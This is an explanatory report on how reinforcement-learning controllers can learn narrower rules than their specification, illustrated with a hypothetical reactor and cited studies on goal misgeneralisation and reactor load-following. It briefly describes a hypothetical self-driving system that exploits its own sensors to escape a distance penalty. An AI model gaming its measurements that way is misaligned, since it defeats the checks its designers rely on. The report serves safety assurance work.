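# Specification and edge-case coverage for controllers trained by reinforcement learning

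## The problem and the reactor example

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training programs to make sequences of decisions. The program tries an action and receives a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase its total future score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats the field as a framework for making decisions under uncertainty, with delayed consequences and limited information. Most machinery is operated under these conditions. Engineers have tried reinforcement learning on heating and cooling systems and on robots. *Can We Use Machine Learning to Control Nuclear Power Plants?* (Farber, 2023), a slide deck from Idaho National Laboratory, lists it as one of two typical routes to intelligent control of nuclear plants. The other route uses machine learning to model the plant and a separate controller to run it.

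In this report, a controller is a trained program that maps sensor readings to actions. The people who commission one usually have rules that it must never break. They write these in a specification, which states what the controller must and must not do and where that applies. Training does not use the specification directly. It adjusts the controller to earn reward in the situations it encounters during training, so the controller can learn a narrower rule than the specified one if the narrower rule also fits those situations. The difference may go unnoticed until the plant enters a situation that training did not include.

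### How a controller learns from reward

The *state* is a snapshot of the system at one moment. A reactor's state includes its power, the position of its control rods, and the temperature and flow of its coolant. An *action* is what the controller does next, and the *policy*, another name for the trained controller, maps states to actions. A controller receives only sensor readings, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that researchers often simplify by assuming that these readings reveal the whole state.

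After each action comes the *reward*, a single number that depends on the state and the action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the cycle that most algorithms share: observe the state, apply an action, observe the next state and the reward. The learning algorithm uses that record to improve the policy, and the cycle starts again. What the algorithm tries to increase is the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later ones counting for less:

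r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Because the sum includes future rewards, a good policy will select an action with a poor reward this minute if it leads to better ones later.

An *episode* is one complete run, from a starting state to a stopping point. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example. Each episode places an agent (the learning program) in a newly generated maze, where it can move up, down, left or right. Reaching a particular object earns +1 and ends the episode, while each move that doesn't reach it earns −0.1. The episode also ends after 200 moves if the agent hasn't reached the object. Without discounting, an agent that arrives on its fifth move scores 0.6, and one that never arrives scores −20. The agent can learn which object to reach, and that it should hurry,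 only from these rewards.

This kind of training takes many attempts (3 million moves per training stage in those mazes), and many of them go badly, so controllers for dangerous systems are trained in a *simulator*, a program that calculates how the plant would respond to each action. Whoever sets up the simulator also decides how episodes begin, what goes wrong in them and how often. Those choices determine the *training distribution*, which is the set of conditions met in training and how often each occurred. Conditions absent or nearly absent from training are *out of distribution*.

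### A controller with one rule to obey

What follows is a thought experiment with invented figures. It describes no real plant and no published experiment.

A nuclear reactor produces heat by splitting atomic nuclei. Each split releases neutrons, some of which split more nuclei. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them lowers the power and withdrawing them raises it. Coolant flows past the fuel and carries the heat away. If the power rises while too little coolant is flowing, the fuel can overheat.

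Once a minute, the controller reads the sensors and then inserts the control rods a little, holds them where they are, or withdraws them a little. The designers have one rule in mind, the *intended rule*: never withdraw control rods while coolant flow is below 60% of normal. They reward the controller for keeping the power close to the level that the operators request and heavily penalize any withdrawal below 60% flow, at any temperature, so the reward correctly reflects the intended rule.

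The simulated episodes include plenty of running at normal flow, with the coolant sometimes above 310 °C and sometimes below. Low flow occurs only when a pump trips (shuts itself off) while the reactor is at full power. Less coolant then passes the same hot fuel, so it heats up, and in every training episode with low flow the coolant was hotter than 310 °C. The *learned rule*, meaning the rule the trained controller actually follows, is to hold back only if flow is below 60% *and* the coolant is hotter than 310 °C.

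Now the operators start the reactor with the coolant at 280 °C, below its full-power temperature, and flow still below 60%. They request more power, and the controller withdraws the rods. Both sensors work, and the controller receives both readings. Once the coolant warms past 310 °C, the learned rule will prevent further withdrawal, but some of the rods will already be out.

| Coolant flow | Coolant temperature | Intended rule | Learned rule | Met in training? |
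|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | above 310 °C | may withdraw | may withdraw | yes |
| 60% or more | 310 °C or cooler | may withdraw | may withdraw | yes |
| below 60% | above 310 °C | must not withdraw | must not withdraw | yes, after pump trips |
| below 60% | 310 °C or cooler | must not withdraw | **may withdraw** | **never** |

The bottom row is the *disagreement region*, the conditions in which the two rules call for different actions. The rules earn the same reward in every row that training filled, so training could not distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls such a training environment ambiguous between two objectives. The bottom row is also an *edge case*, a rare condition or combination of conditions. The training distribution included low flow and cool coolant separately, but not together. The usual measure is *coverage*, the share of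 a stated list of conditions that training or testing has visited. Coverage here is three out of four, but the missing quarter contains the entire disagreement region.

The reactor is hypothetical, but researchers have deliberately produced the same pattern. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, they always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, much as the two reactor rules had. Varying a coin's position is easier to think of than varying the temperature at which pumps fail.

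### Three faults that look alike from outside

The plant's log for the cold start shows low flow, 280 °C and a withdrawal. Safety engineers call a system's departure from specified or expected behaviour a *failure*, and the cause of that departure a *fault*. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out these terms. At least three different faults could have produced this log entry, and they need different repairs.

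Suppose the designers had written, "After a pump trip, do not withdraw rods until flow recovers to 60%." The rule is natural for someone thinking about pump trips, but it leaves out the cold start. The withdrawal therefore breaks no written rule, and a tester who checks the controller against the document will record a pass. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "specification" to mean the whole task of conveying to a learning system what its designers want, and notes that intentions are often hard to express in precise mathematical language. Conventional engineering has the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby count engineers' assumptions about a system's environment among the most difficult and fault-prone parts of the job.

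The omission can also be in the reward. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that loses points for driving too close to other cars and learns to exploit weaknesses in its own sensors so that they no longer register the distance. The designers cared about the actual distance, but the penalty depended on what the sensors measured.

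The reactor example above shows a **gap in training**. The written rule and the penalty both cover the cold start, but no training episode included one, and the controller competently does the wrong thing there. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new conditions after training with correct rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three objectives: the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind; the design objective, which they build into the reward; and the revealed objective, which best describes what the system does. An omission in the specification is a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, whereas with a gap in training the design objective is fine but the system's behaviour departs from it.

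**Incompetence.** Perhaps the controller cannot handle a cold start with low flow. Its output there is close to arbitrary, so it withdraws the control rods this minute, inserts them the next, and withdraws them again. The log entry for the minute in question would look the same.

Shah and colleagues show both goal misgeneralisation and incompetence in a single agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a partner program that knew the order often led the way. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was incompetence. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralisation. It avoided every obstacle while following the partner and accumulated negative reward, even though its inputs included the reward. Its competence made the result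 worse, since an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

To tell the two apart, Shah and colleagues ask whether the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting. They count it as capable if a little extra tuning would get it there much faster than learning from scratch. They call this definition provisional, and it is less informative for the reactor because holding the rods still is so easy to learn. A longer stretch of the log is probably better evidence. If the power climbs smoothly to the requested level, that suggests the controller has learned a narrower rule. Rods that jitter in and out are more likely a sign that it just isn't capable in the new setting.

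In Brown and Young's experiment, agents in unfamiliar mazes usually remained competent and had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained into them. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to seek one object, or two different ones in succession, and then gave each agent a choice between pairs of objects in mazes unlike those of its training. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking. These are toy mazes, and Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their own examples to show the effect, so neither result shows how often to expect it in a power plant.

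The diagnosis matters because more practice is the obvious cure for incompetence but may not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that improving a system's predictions of what its actions will do can make goal misgeneralisation worse, since the system then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. In the reactor, extra practice on cold starts at normal flow would make the controller better at raising power from cold, but the bottom row of the table would stay empty.

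### Why ordinary code review does not help

If a programmer had written the controller by hand, the learned rule would be visible in the code as a line such as `if flow < 0.60 and temperature > 310: do not withdraw`. A reviewer checking the code against the specification would ask where the temperature condition came from. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, standard practice in safety engineering requires engineers to check that a program meets its specification and to show that any part not derived from the requirements, such as this condition, can do no unacceptable harm.

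A controller trained by reinforcement learning is usually a neural network, which contains no such line. The network multiplies the sensor readings by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this in each layer until it produces one score for each action. A small network with ten sensor inputs, two layers of 64 units and three outputs has 5,059 weights, and the number 310 need not be among them. The threshold results from many weights acting together, and the same weights also determine how the controller behaves in normal operation.

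Reviewing the program around the weights does not help, because it is a short loop of arithmetic that would be identical for a controller with the intended rule. Measuring code coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run, does not help either, because a single sensor reading runs practically all of the code. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of the car industry's methods, cites software inspections and code-coverage measures as examples of what safety standards require, and concludes that some of the standards' requirements cannot apply to units built by machine learning.

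Salay and colleagues assessed 34 techniques that the first edition of ISO 26262, the safety standard for software in road vehicles, lists for individual software units. About 40% did not apply to a learned component at all. The walk-through, in which reviewers step through the code together, would need adapting because nobody can follow a network's workings that way. Retraining can also produce a network with similar behaviour but quite different weights, so what a reviewer had worked out about the old network may not carry over.

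Testing techniques that treat the program as a closed box carry over better to learned controllers. In one of them, boundary-value analysis, testers try inputs on either side of every threshold in the specification. For the reactor they would try 59% and 61% flow, and if they reached 59% by tripping a pump at full power, the controller would pass. They would have no particular reason to try 309 °C and 311 °C, because 310 °C doesn't appear in any document.

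Farber writes that regulatory requirements for nuclear plant control systems already consider determinism, simplicity, explainability and verifiability, among other things, and that many machine-learning algorithms are black boxes. He proposes leaving direct control to conventional methods and giving machine learning a supervisory role. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, machine-learning systems are hard to vouch for because developers arrive at their behaviour by experiment, over a limited set of examples, and never gain the necessary understanding of how the systems work internally.

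Anyone who builds or approves such a controller first needs to know why reward leaves the bottom row unspecified and how learned reactor controllers have behaved outside their training conditions. They can then write the rule, choose the training and test conditions, and work out what a test record with no failures proves. The later steps are to search for conditions that make the controller fail, prove properties of its behavior on a model of the plant, inspect the network's internals, add a guard that can overrule the controller in operation, and decide whether to accept it.

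## Why reward does not settle behaviour in conditions never visited

The reactor designers' penalty covered cold starts, but no training episode included one, so neither that penalty nor a larger one could have influenced how the controller behaved during them.

### How the return weights each state

Training tries to increase the *expected return*, which is the return averaged over the episodes that a policy may run through. The return adds up rewards minute by minute, but one can group the same terms by state:

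J(π) = Σₛ d(s) × r(s)

Here J(π) is the expected return of the policy π, r(s) is the average reward it earns in state s, and d(s) measures how often it is there, with later visits counting for less:

d(s) = P(in s at minute 0) + γ P(in s at minute 1) + γ² P(in s at minute 2) + …

Each state's reward counts toward the total in proportion to d(s), which is how often the controller visits that state. If d(s) is zero, a penalty there has no effect on the total, whether it is one point or a million.

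Suppose two policies choose the same action in every state the first one ever visits, but different actions elsewhere. They start an episode in the same state and take the same action, so they have the same probabilities for the next state. Any state they can reach next is also one the first policy visits, so they agree there too, and this repeats until the episode ends. The second policy never reaches a state where it would act differently, so both have the same d(s) and earn the same return under any reward function. A reactor controller with the intended rule and one with the learned rule are two such policies, so more training on the same kind of episodes cannot separate their scores.

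Individual updates have the same limitation. Most of the agents in this section learned by policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network's weights in the direction that raises J(π) fastest. The formula for that direction is also a sum over states weighted by d(s), so an unvisited state contributes nothing to it. The controller's behaviour in that state can still change, because the same weights produce the network's output in every state.

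### Rare conditions count for little

Suppose the designers add the cold start to one training episode in 10,000, and the learned rule loses 50 points each time. The average loss is then 0.005 points per episode. If the simulator runs 1,000 episodes between updates, about nine in ten updates will include no cold starts. Multiplying the penalty by ten changes the average as much as making cold starts ten times as common, but it has no effect if no cold starts occur.

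Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem to this effect in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the unintended goal perfectly there and still fall well short on the intended one. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, an agent that always pursues the unintended goal loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training rarely finds the best policy, but it usually ends within some margin ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, the agent with the wrong goal falls within that margin, so training can produce it. If distinguishing levels then make up a fraction β of those the agent meets in use, and it can lose more than C in each, its average loss in use can exceed βC.

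The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. To find out, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained simulated mice to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and varied the share of exceptions from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes, the mice kept heading for the corner unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests also required about 10% exceptions. In a third task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough, and much longer training lowered that share only slightly.

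Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun levels made the agent run past it much less often. So there is no standard percentage for designers to copy from one task to another.

CoinRun also shows how easily one can misread a partial success. In a rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end got the coin in 59.13% of levels where its position was random. A baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, and the trained agent made no attempt to seek the coin out, so its success rate doesn't show that it had half-learned the task. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own version, their agent's reward hardly changed, because it had been bumping into coins on its way to the end.

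### What fills the gap

When two rules earn the same reward, some other part of training has to determine which one the controller learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. They illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the length of the illness in days. A disease with a transmission rate of 0.5 a day that lasts 5 days grows at 0.5 − 1/5 = 0.3, and one with a rate of 0.4 that lasts 10 days grows at 0.4 − 1/10 = 0.3, so it is impossible to tell them apart from the early data. In their simulation, two such fits matched the early cases equally well but predicted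 peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Which fit the procedure returned depended on its starting value.

A random number generator normally sets a neural network's **initial weights**, the thousands or millions of values it has before training. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changing only the generator's seed. The copies averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images did not usefully predict its score on the pixelated ones.

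A medical model from the same study is more like the reactor example. It looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers trained ten copies that differed only in their random starting weights for the last stage of training. Two of them had nearly identical patterns of confidence on photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, but markedly different patterns on a fifth type. These models classify pictures rather than control anything, but the designers likewise cannot tell from their usual test which copy they have.

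Behaviour in unvisited conditions also depends on the **structure of the learning system**. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated the return still to come. Both learned from the same episodes and rewards. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions against the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. An actor that favoured the positions the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall.

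Training can also favour whichever goal is **easier to learn**. Langosco and colleagues expect an unintended goal to win when it depends on simpler features than the intended one, or when the agent makes progress towards it more often. In one of their mazes, the training target was always a yellow diagonal line. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape. In another maze, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and training supplied twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

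The partner-following agent that Shah and colleagues studied may be a similar case, although unlike most examples in this literature, it was not built to fail. The agent received no reward for following its partner, but it was also trained to predict where the partner was. That probably made following easier to learn than checking the order of the spheres against the rewards.

Updates made for visited states can also affect the controller's behaviour in unvisited ones. In training, the reactor controller often earned reward for raising power from a cool state at normal flow. Each resulting update strengthened the link between cool coolant and withdrawing the rods. The same weights determine what the controller does at 280 °C with low flow, where no training example weakened that link.

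These influences can make trained controllers behave differently from one another or push them all toward the same behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues' copies diverged from one another, while Langosco and colleagues' agents failed consistently across seeds. If the reactor's designers train ten controllers and only some withdraw the rods in a cold start, the designers have learned that training did not determine what a controller does there. If all ten agree, they may share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence that they follow the intended rule.

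### How a controller narrows its own experience

In the formula for the return, d(s) depends on the policy, which changes during training. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own training examples, so its experience narrows as it improves, whereas an image classifier's training pictures stay the same however well it performs.

Early in training, the reactor controller makes withdrawals at low flow and is penalised for them. It soon stops making them, so its later episodes contain hardly any evidence about where withdrawal is wrong.

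A controller can also learn to avoid every state in a row of the reactor table. Suppose, contrary to the original example, that the untrained controller sometimes inserts the rods too far after a pump trip, so that the coolant falls below 310 °C while flow is still low. Withdrawing the rods in that state earns penalties, and the controller begins to learn that the rule applies regardless of temperature. As it becomes more skilled, it inserts the rods only as far as needed, so the coolant stays hot and the controller no longer encounters cool coolant with low flow. Later updates, made for other states, can undo what it learned about this one. A coverage count over the whole training run would still mark that row as visited.

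Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call the cause *policy confounding*. The policy creates a correlation between observations and rewards, and the agent then relies on it. The researchers demonstrated this in a small maze where the agent receives a green or purple signal at the start, which it can remember, and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. Once the agent has settled on one path for green and another for purple, it no longer needs to remember the signal, since its position shows which one it received. When they then put ice in the middle of the maze, the agent slipped from one path to the other and could no longer choose the correct goal.

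In the original maze, both positions were possible with either signal, and an agent still moving at random would have encountered every combination. Agents trained with PPO, a common method that learns only from recent episodes, at first improved on both the ordinary maze and the icy one. With more training, their scores on the icy maze fell as they settled on particular paths.

The effect depended on how much old experience the learning algorithm kept. DQN, a method that stores past steps and reuses them, stayed optimal on the ice when it could store 100,000 steps, but got worse when it kept only the last 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but random noise was not enough in a second maze with a key and a door. These are tiny environments, and Suau and colleagues leave open how far the effect extends to realistic ones. *Breaking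 Habits* (2025), a follow-up, lists five other studies between 2018 and 2024 that report the effect.

A controller's success can also take it into states that training left out. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples (+1 each) while avoiding monsters (−1 per collision). Shields earned nothing, but a shielded agent destroyed any monster that hit it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, with monsters present almost throughout, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Its training had included rewards for apples and none for shields, so it had some of the information it needed, but not enough. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

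### Armstrong's argument about conditional rules

Stuart Armstrong, who writes about the control of AI systems, reached a similar conclusion in 2015 with a thought experiment. He asked whether a system that behaves well whenever some fact X is true would also behave well when X is false. In his example, X is the death of the US president on 1 April, and the vice president would start a nuclear war on taking office. A system might follow the rule "if the vice president ever becomes president, launch a coup", which prevents the war if X is true and does nothing if the president lives. But whenever X is true, another rule, "launch a coup on 2 April", leads to the same action, and that rule is disastrous if the president is still alive.

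In the reactor, X is the condition that the coolant is hotter than 310 °C. While X holds, nobody can tell from watching the controller which of the two rules it follows.

Armstrong argued that hiding X from the system might not work, because the system could depend on something closely tied to X, such as news reports of the death. Removing the temperature reading from the controller's inputs has the same weakness. Pressure, rod position and time since start-up would all differ between a cold start and a pump trip at full power, so a network could use any of them in place of temperature.

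In a follow-up, *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong proposed that the system's values should depend only on variables that leave X out and form natural categories. "Nuclear war" would qualify, whereas "nuclear war if X, peace if not X" would not. He conceded that if this requirement fails, behaviour outside X can become undefined. Nothing would push the system towards or away from harm there, and he thought this could still be dangerous.

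In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's episode 18, he used a broader term for the difficulty, *model splintering*, in which the concepts behind a goal or a reward function break down. Something like this happens in the reactor. Throughout training, flow was low exactly when a pump had just failed, but in a cold start flow is low without a pump failure.

Armstrong's argument shows that good behaviour under X does not guarantee good behaviour outside it. A sceptic's strongest objection concerns how likely a trained network is to learn the bad rule, which the argument does not estimate.

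### When networks extend the sensible rule

Networks often extend a sensible rule to states they never visited in training, so the visitation argument does not imply that their behaviour there is arbitrary. For example, a CoinRun agent tested on newly generated levels still jumps over the obstacles competently. Much of the evidence of networks failing to generalise this way comes from tasks that researchers designed to produce such failures.

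Modest variety in training also helps considerably. In Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere. On this view, the reactor's designers should vary their simulator widely and expect the controller to learn that low flow is what matters.

That advice is sound, but the variety has to be of the right kind. CoinRun's training levels already differed in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues also moved the cheese around within a patch in the corner of a maze. As they enlarged the patch, the agent did better in mazes with the cheese anywhere, but the agent still used location as a stand-in for cheese until the patch was quite large. Training on ten thousand pump trips with different pumps, speeds and power levels would make the reactor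 controller better at pump trips, but the bottom row would stay empty unless some of those trips had cool coolant.

A model that generalizes well can also fail abruptly at an edge case. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten examples of sums with exactly two unknowns, in which it had to ask the user for the missing values. It then correctly handled sums with one or three unknowns. When a sum had no unknowns, it still asked questions such as "What's 6?" before answering.

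In the reactor example, the intended rule seems simpler than the learned rule because it depends on one reading instead of two. A network with only flow and temperature as inputs might well learn the intended rule, though the original example assumes that it did not. The intended rule can lose this advantage in at least two ways.

To a network, a rule with two readings can be about as simple as a rule with one. Let u be 0 at normal flow and 1 at the low flow that remains after a pump trip, and let T be the coolant temperature. Consider a controller that holds the rods whenever

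u + (T − 310)/20 > 1

After a pump trip, u is 1 and the controller holds only when T is above 310 °C. At normal flow, u is 0 and it would hold only above 330 °C, a temperature we assume training never reached. The weighted sum therefore gives the right action in every training state. In the cold start, the sum is 1 + (280 − 310)/20 = −0.5, which is below the threshold of 1 for holding, so the controller can withdraw.

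Training may well lead towards such a sum. The coolant was hot in every state where the controller learned from the penalty to hold, so early updates would tend to increase the weights on both temperature and flow. Once the controller acts correctly in all the training states, the reward creates no pressure to lower the temperature weight again.

The other way is to give the controller an input that is simpler than the intended one. Suppose it also receives the on/off pump-trip alarm. In training, the alarm was on whenever flow was below 60%, so "hold while the alarm is on" fits every episode and needs no threshold. During a cold start no pump has tripped, so the alarm is off. The preference for simple rules therefore favours the wrong one. Suau and colleagues prove that the smallest set of inputs that suffices under one policy can include an input that the task as a whole never requires.

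How simple a rule is for the network therefore depends on which signals the designers supply, how they scale them, and which signals rose and fell together in training. The designers control all of this before training starts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy, which makes distinguishing levels more common in training, assumes that designers can simulate those levels and that the reward is correct in them. The reactor's simulator could run a cold start and the penalty already covers one, so the designers meet both conditions and only have to think of including cold starts in training.

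## How learned reactor controllers behave outside their training conditions

The cold start at low flow is a hypothetical case. The closest experiments, nearly all of them simulations, concern *load-following*, the routine raising and lowering of a reactor's power as the grid's demand changes. Their results seem to conflict. One team's controllers failed most of their runs when the requested power changed at short notice, while another team's handled schedules much longer than any they had trained on.

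### A reversed power order

In *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) simulated a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of nuclear power plant, adjusting its output to grid demand for 48 hours at a time. Their controllers adjust the boron dissolved in the coolant. Boron absorbs neutrons, so injecting it lowers the power and diluting it with water raises the power. A separate automatic rule moves the control rods.

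The safety limit concerns the *axial offset*, which compares the power of the core's upper and lower halves:

axial offset = (power of one half − power of the other) / total power

The offset must stay within 5 percentage points of a reference value that depends on the power demanded. If the reference is zero, a 52%–48% split of power between the two halves of the core gives an offset of 4%, which is within the limit, while a 53%–47% split gives 6%, which exceeds it. Uneven power can overheat the fuel in one half even when the total power is normal.

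These controllers learned by imitating an expert, a method called *behaviour cloning*, rather than from reward. The expert was a program that uses *model predictive control*. It runs a model of the reactor 30 minutes ahead, searches for the injections that keep the offset closest to its reference without crossing the limit, and repeats the search as the run goes on. Each search can take up to a minute, and the computers built into a plant are slower than the workstation used for the tests. Beja-Battais and colleagues wanted a network to give nearly the same answers at once, so they recorded about 80,000 of the expert's decisions and trained networks to reproduce them.

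The argument about unvisited states also applies to imitation, because the training error is an average over the recorded states. To cover more states, Beja-Battais and colleagues let each network run the simulated reactor, had the expert work out what it would have done in the states the network reached, and added those answers to the training data. This helps a network recover from its own small mistakes, but it doesn't introduce new kinds of power order.

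The researchers trained 20 copies of each of four network designs, each with a different random seed, and tested them on two sets of runs. One set had 500 new power schedules from the same generator as the training schedules. The other had 175 runs in which the power order changed direction at short notice, as when the grid operator has planned a rise and then asks for a cut within the last half hour. Training contained no such reversals. Both sets included only runs in which the expert stayed within the limit. To pass a run, a controller had to stay within the limit at every time step for 48 hours.

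| Test runs | Network alone | Network with a safety check | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 like those in training | 94–97% | 99.8–99.9% | 100% |
| 175 with reversed orders | 10–26% | 98.5–98.7% | 100% |

Each range runs from the worst design's average to the best's. Copies of the same design varied a good deal around these averages. The design that did best on the ordinary runs passed 97.4% of them, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points across its 20 copies. On the reversals it passed 24.8%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. D'Amour and colleagues saw the same pattern in their image classifiers.

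The drop may not be due entirely to a gap in training, since Beja-Battais and colleagues note that the reversals are also harder to follow. They tested the networks without retraining them, so their results don't separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty. The expert's perfect score doesn't separate them either, because the researchers kept only runs that the expert could pass. Training a network on data that includes some reversals would show how much each contributed.

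Still, the failures resemble those in the bottom row of the reactor table. The networks had been trained on rising and falling orders, but not on an abrupt switch from one to the other.

Beja-Battais and colleagues prevented most of the failures by adding a safety check. At each time step, the check simulates the network's proposed injections over the next 30 minutes. If the offset stays within the limit throughout, the network's action goes ahead; otherwise, the expert takes over. The check rejected 1.6% of time steps on the ordinary runs and 3.1% on the reversals. Rejecting so few steps could prevent most of the failures because a single stretch outside the limit is enough to fail a 48-hour run.

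The combination has no formal guarantee. An action can pass a 30-minute forecast and still lead to a state from which no safe action remains, and the forecast's accuracy depends on its model. The plant also has to keep the slow expert available, and the expert has to work in conditions where the network fails. In the hypothetical reactor, such a check would stop the cold-start withdrawal only if someone had programmed the 60% rule into it.

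### Accurate imitation and broken limits

*Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026), a shorter companion paper by the same three researchers, argues against relying on how closely a network copies the expert to predict these failures. On 1,000 ordinary runs, the closest imitator differed from the expert's actions by 0.68% on average and stayed within the limit in 95.3% of runs, while another network differed by 0.78% and stayed within it in 97.8%. Across all four designs, the share of safe runs varied by almost 6 percentage points, although imitation errors were similar.

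The longer study weakens this finding somewhat. When results were averaged over 20 copies, the two designs that imitated the expert most closely also stayed within the limit most often. The remaining exception is a plain network that imitated the expert more closely but did not become safer when Beja-Battais and colleagues doubled its size. However, the change in safety was smaller than the usual difference between copies.

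In both papers, networks whose actions were within about 1% of the expert's on average still broke the limit in 2 to 8% of ordinary runs. An average over a whole run can hide the few moments when the exact action matters. In one example from the companion paper, rising power suddenly had to fall about 15 hours into a run, and the network let the offset drop below −5%. The longer study went on to test reversals of this kind.

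*ISNPS Tech Report 101* describes a microreactor project at the University of New Mexico in which a network trained on recorded start-ups predicted the correct control-rod position with up to 99.95% accuracy on start-up data generated in advance. The network performed poorly once the researchers put it in the controller. A likely reason is that a network in control partly determines its own next inputs, so small errors can lead to states unlike those in the recordings.

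A controller trained by reinforcement learning practises on states its own actions produce, which should reduce this mismatch. In *ISNPS Tech Report 105*, the same group used this method instead, and the controller kept the rods within 0.7% of their target positions during a simulated microreactor start-up. This is encouraging for planned start-ups. A start-up with too little coolant flow would be a different test, because the correct action may be not to move the rods to their target positions.

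More training data can greatly improve a controller's performance under normal conditions without addressing unfamiliar ones. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write control-rod commands from simulated examples, without a reward signal. As the number of examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000, the share of runs that came within 1% of the target power rose from 6% to 92%. All of this was under normal conditions, and the researchers state that their results do not yet address abnormal operation or faulty sensors.

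### A reward-trained controller on longer schedules

Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, are much more optimistic about how learned controllers behave in new conditions. They simulated the Holos-Quad, a 22-megawatt (thermal) reactor design that fits in a shipping container. Eight drums surround its core, each with a neutron absorber along one side. Turning the absorbers away from the core raises the power.

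Once a second, the controller receives the current power, the previous power, the next target power and the drum angle, and sets how fast the drums turn. Its reward is 2 minus the power error, measured in percentage points of full power. All training used the same 200-second schedule, in which power falls from 100% to 55% and then rises to 80%.

The researchers then tried three other schedules. Two lasted 200 seconds, one with steeper changes and one with a dip to 30% power. The third lasted 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. For comparison, they used a *PID controller* tuned on the same training schedule. This is the standard industrial kind, and it calculates its action from the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The table gives each controller's average error in percentage points of full power.

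| Controller | Steeper changes | Dip to 30% | 20,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.0064 |
| Learned, one command for all drums | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Learned, eight separate commands | 0.13 | 0.21 | 2.22 |
| Learned, same policy run separately for each drum | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Tunkle and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalises strongly to longer and more complex schedules. The one-command controller's results on the short runs support this. The dip to 30% took the controller well below any power level in its training schedule, and its error was less than half the PID controller's.

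The long run is harder to interpret. It lasted 100 times as long as a training episode, which gave xenon, a fission by-product that absorbs neutrons, time to affect the reactor. Xenon's concentration changes over hours, so it had little effect during training episodes. But it changes very little in any one second, so most of the controller's decisions resembled those in training, though it also had to correct a slow drift.

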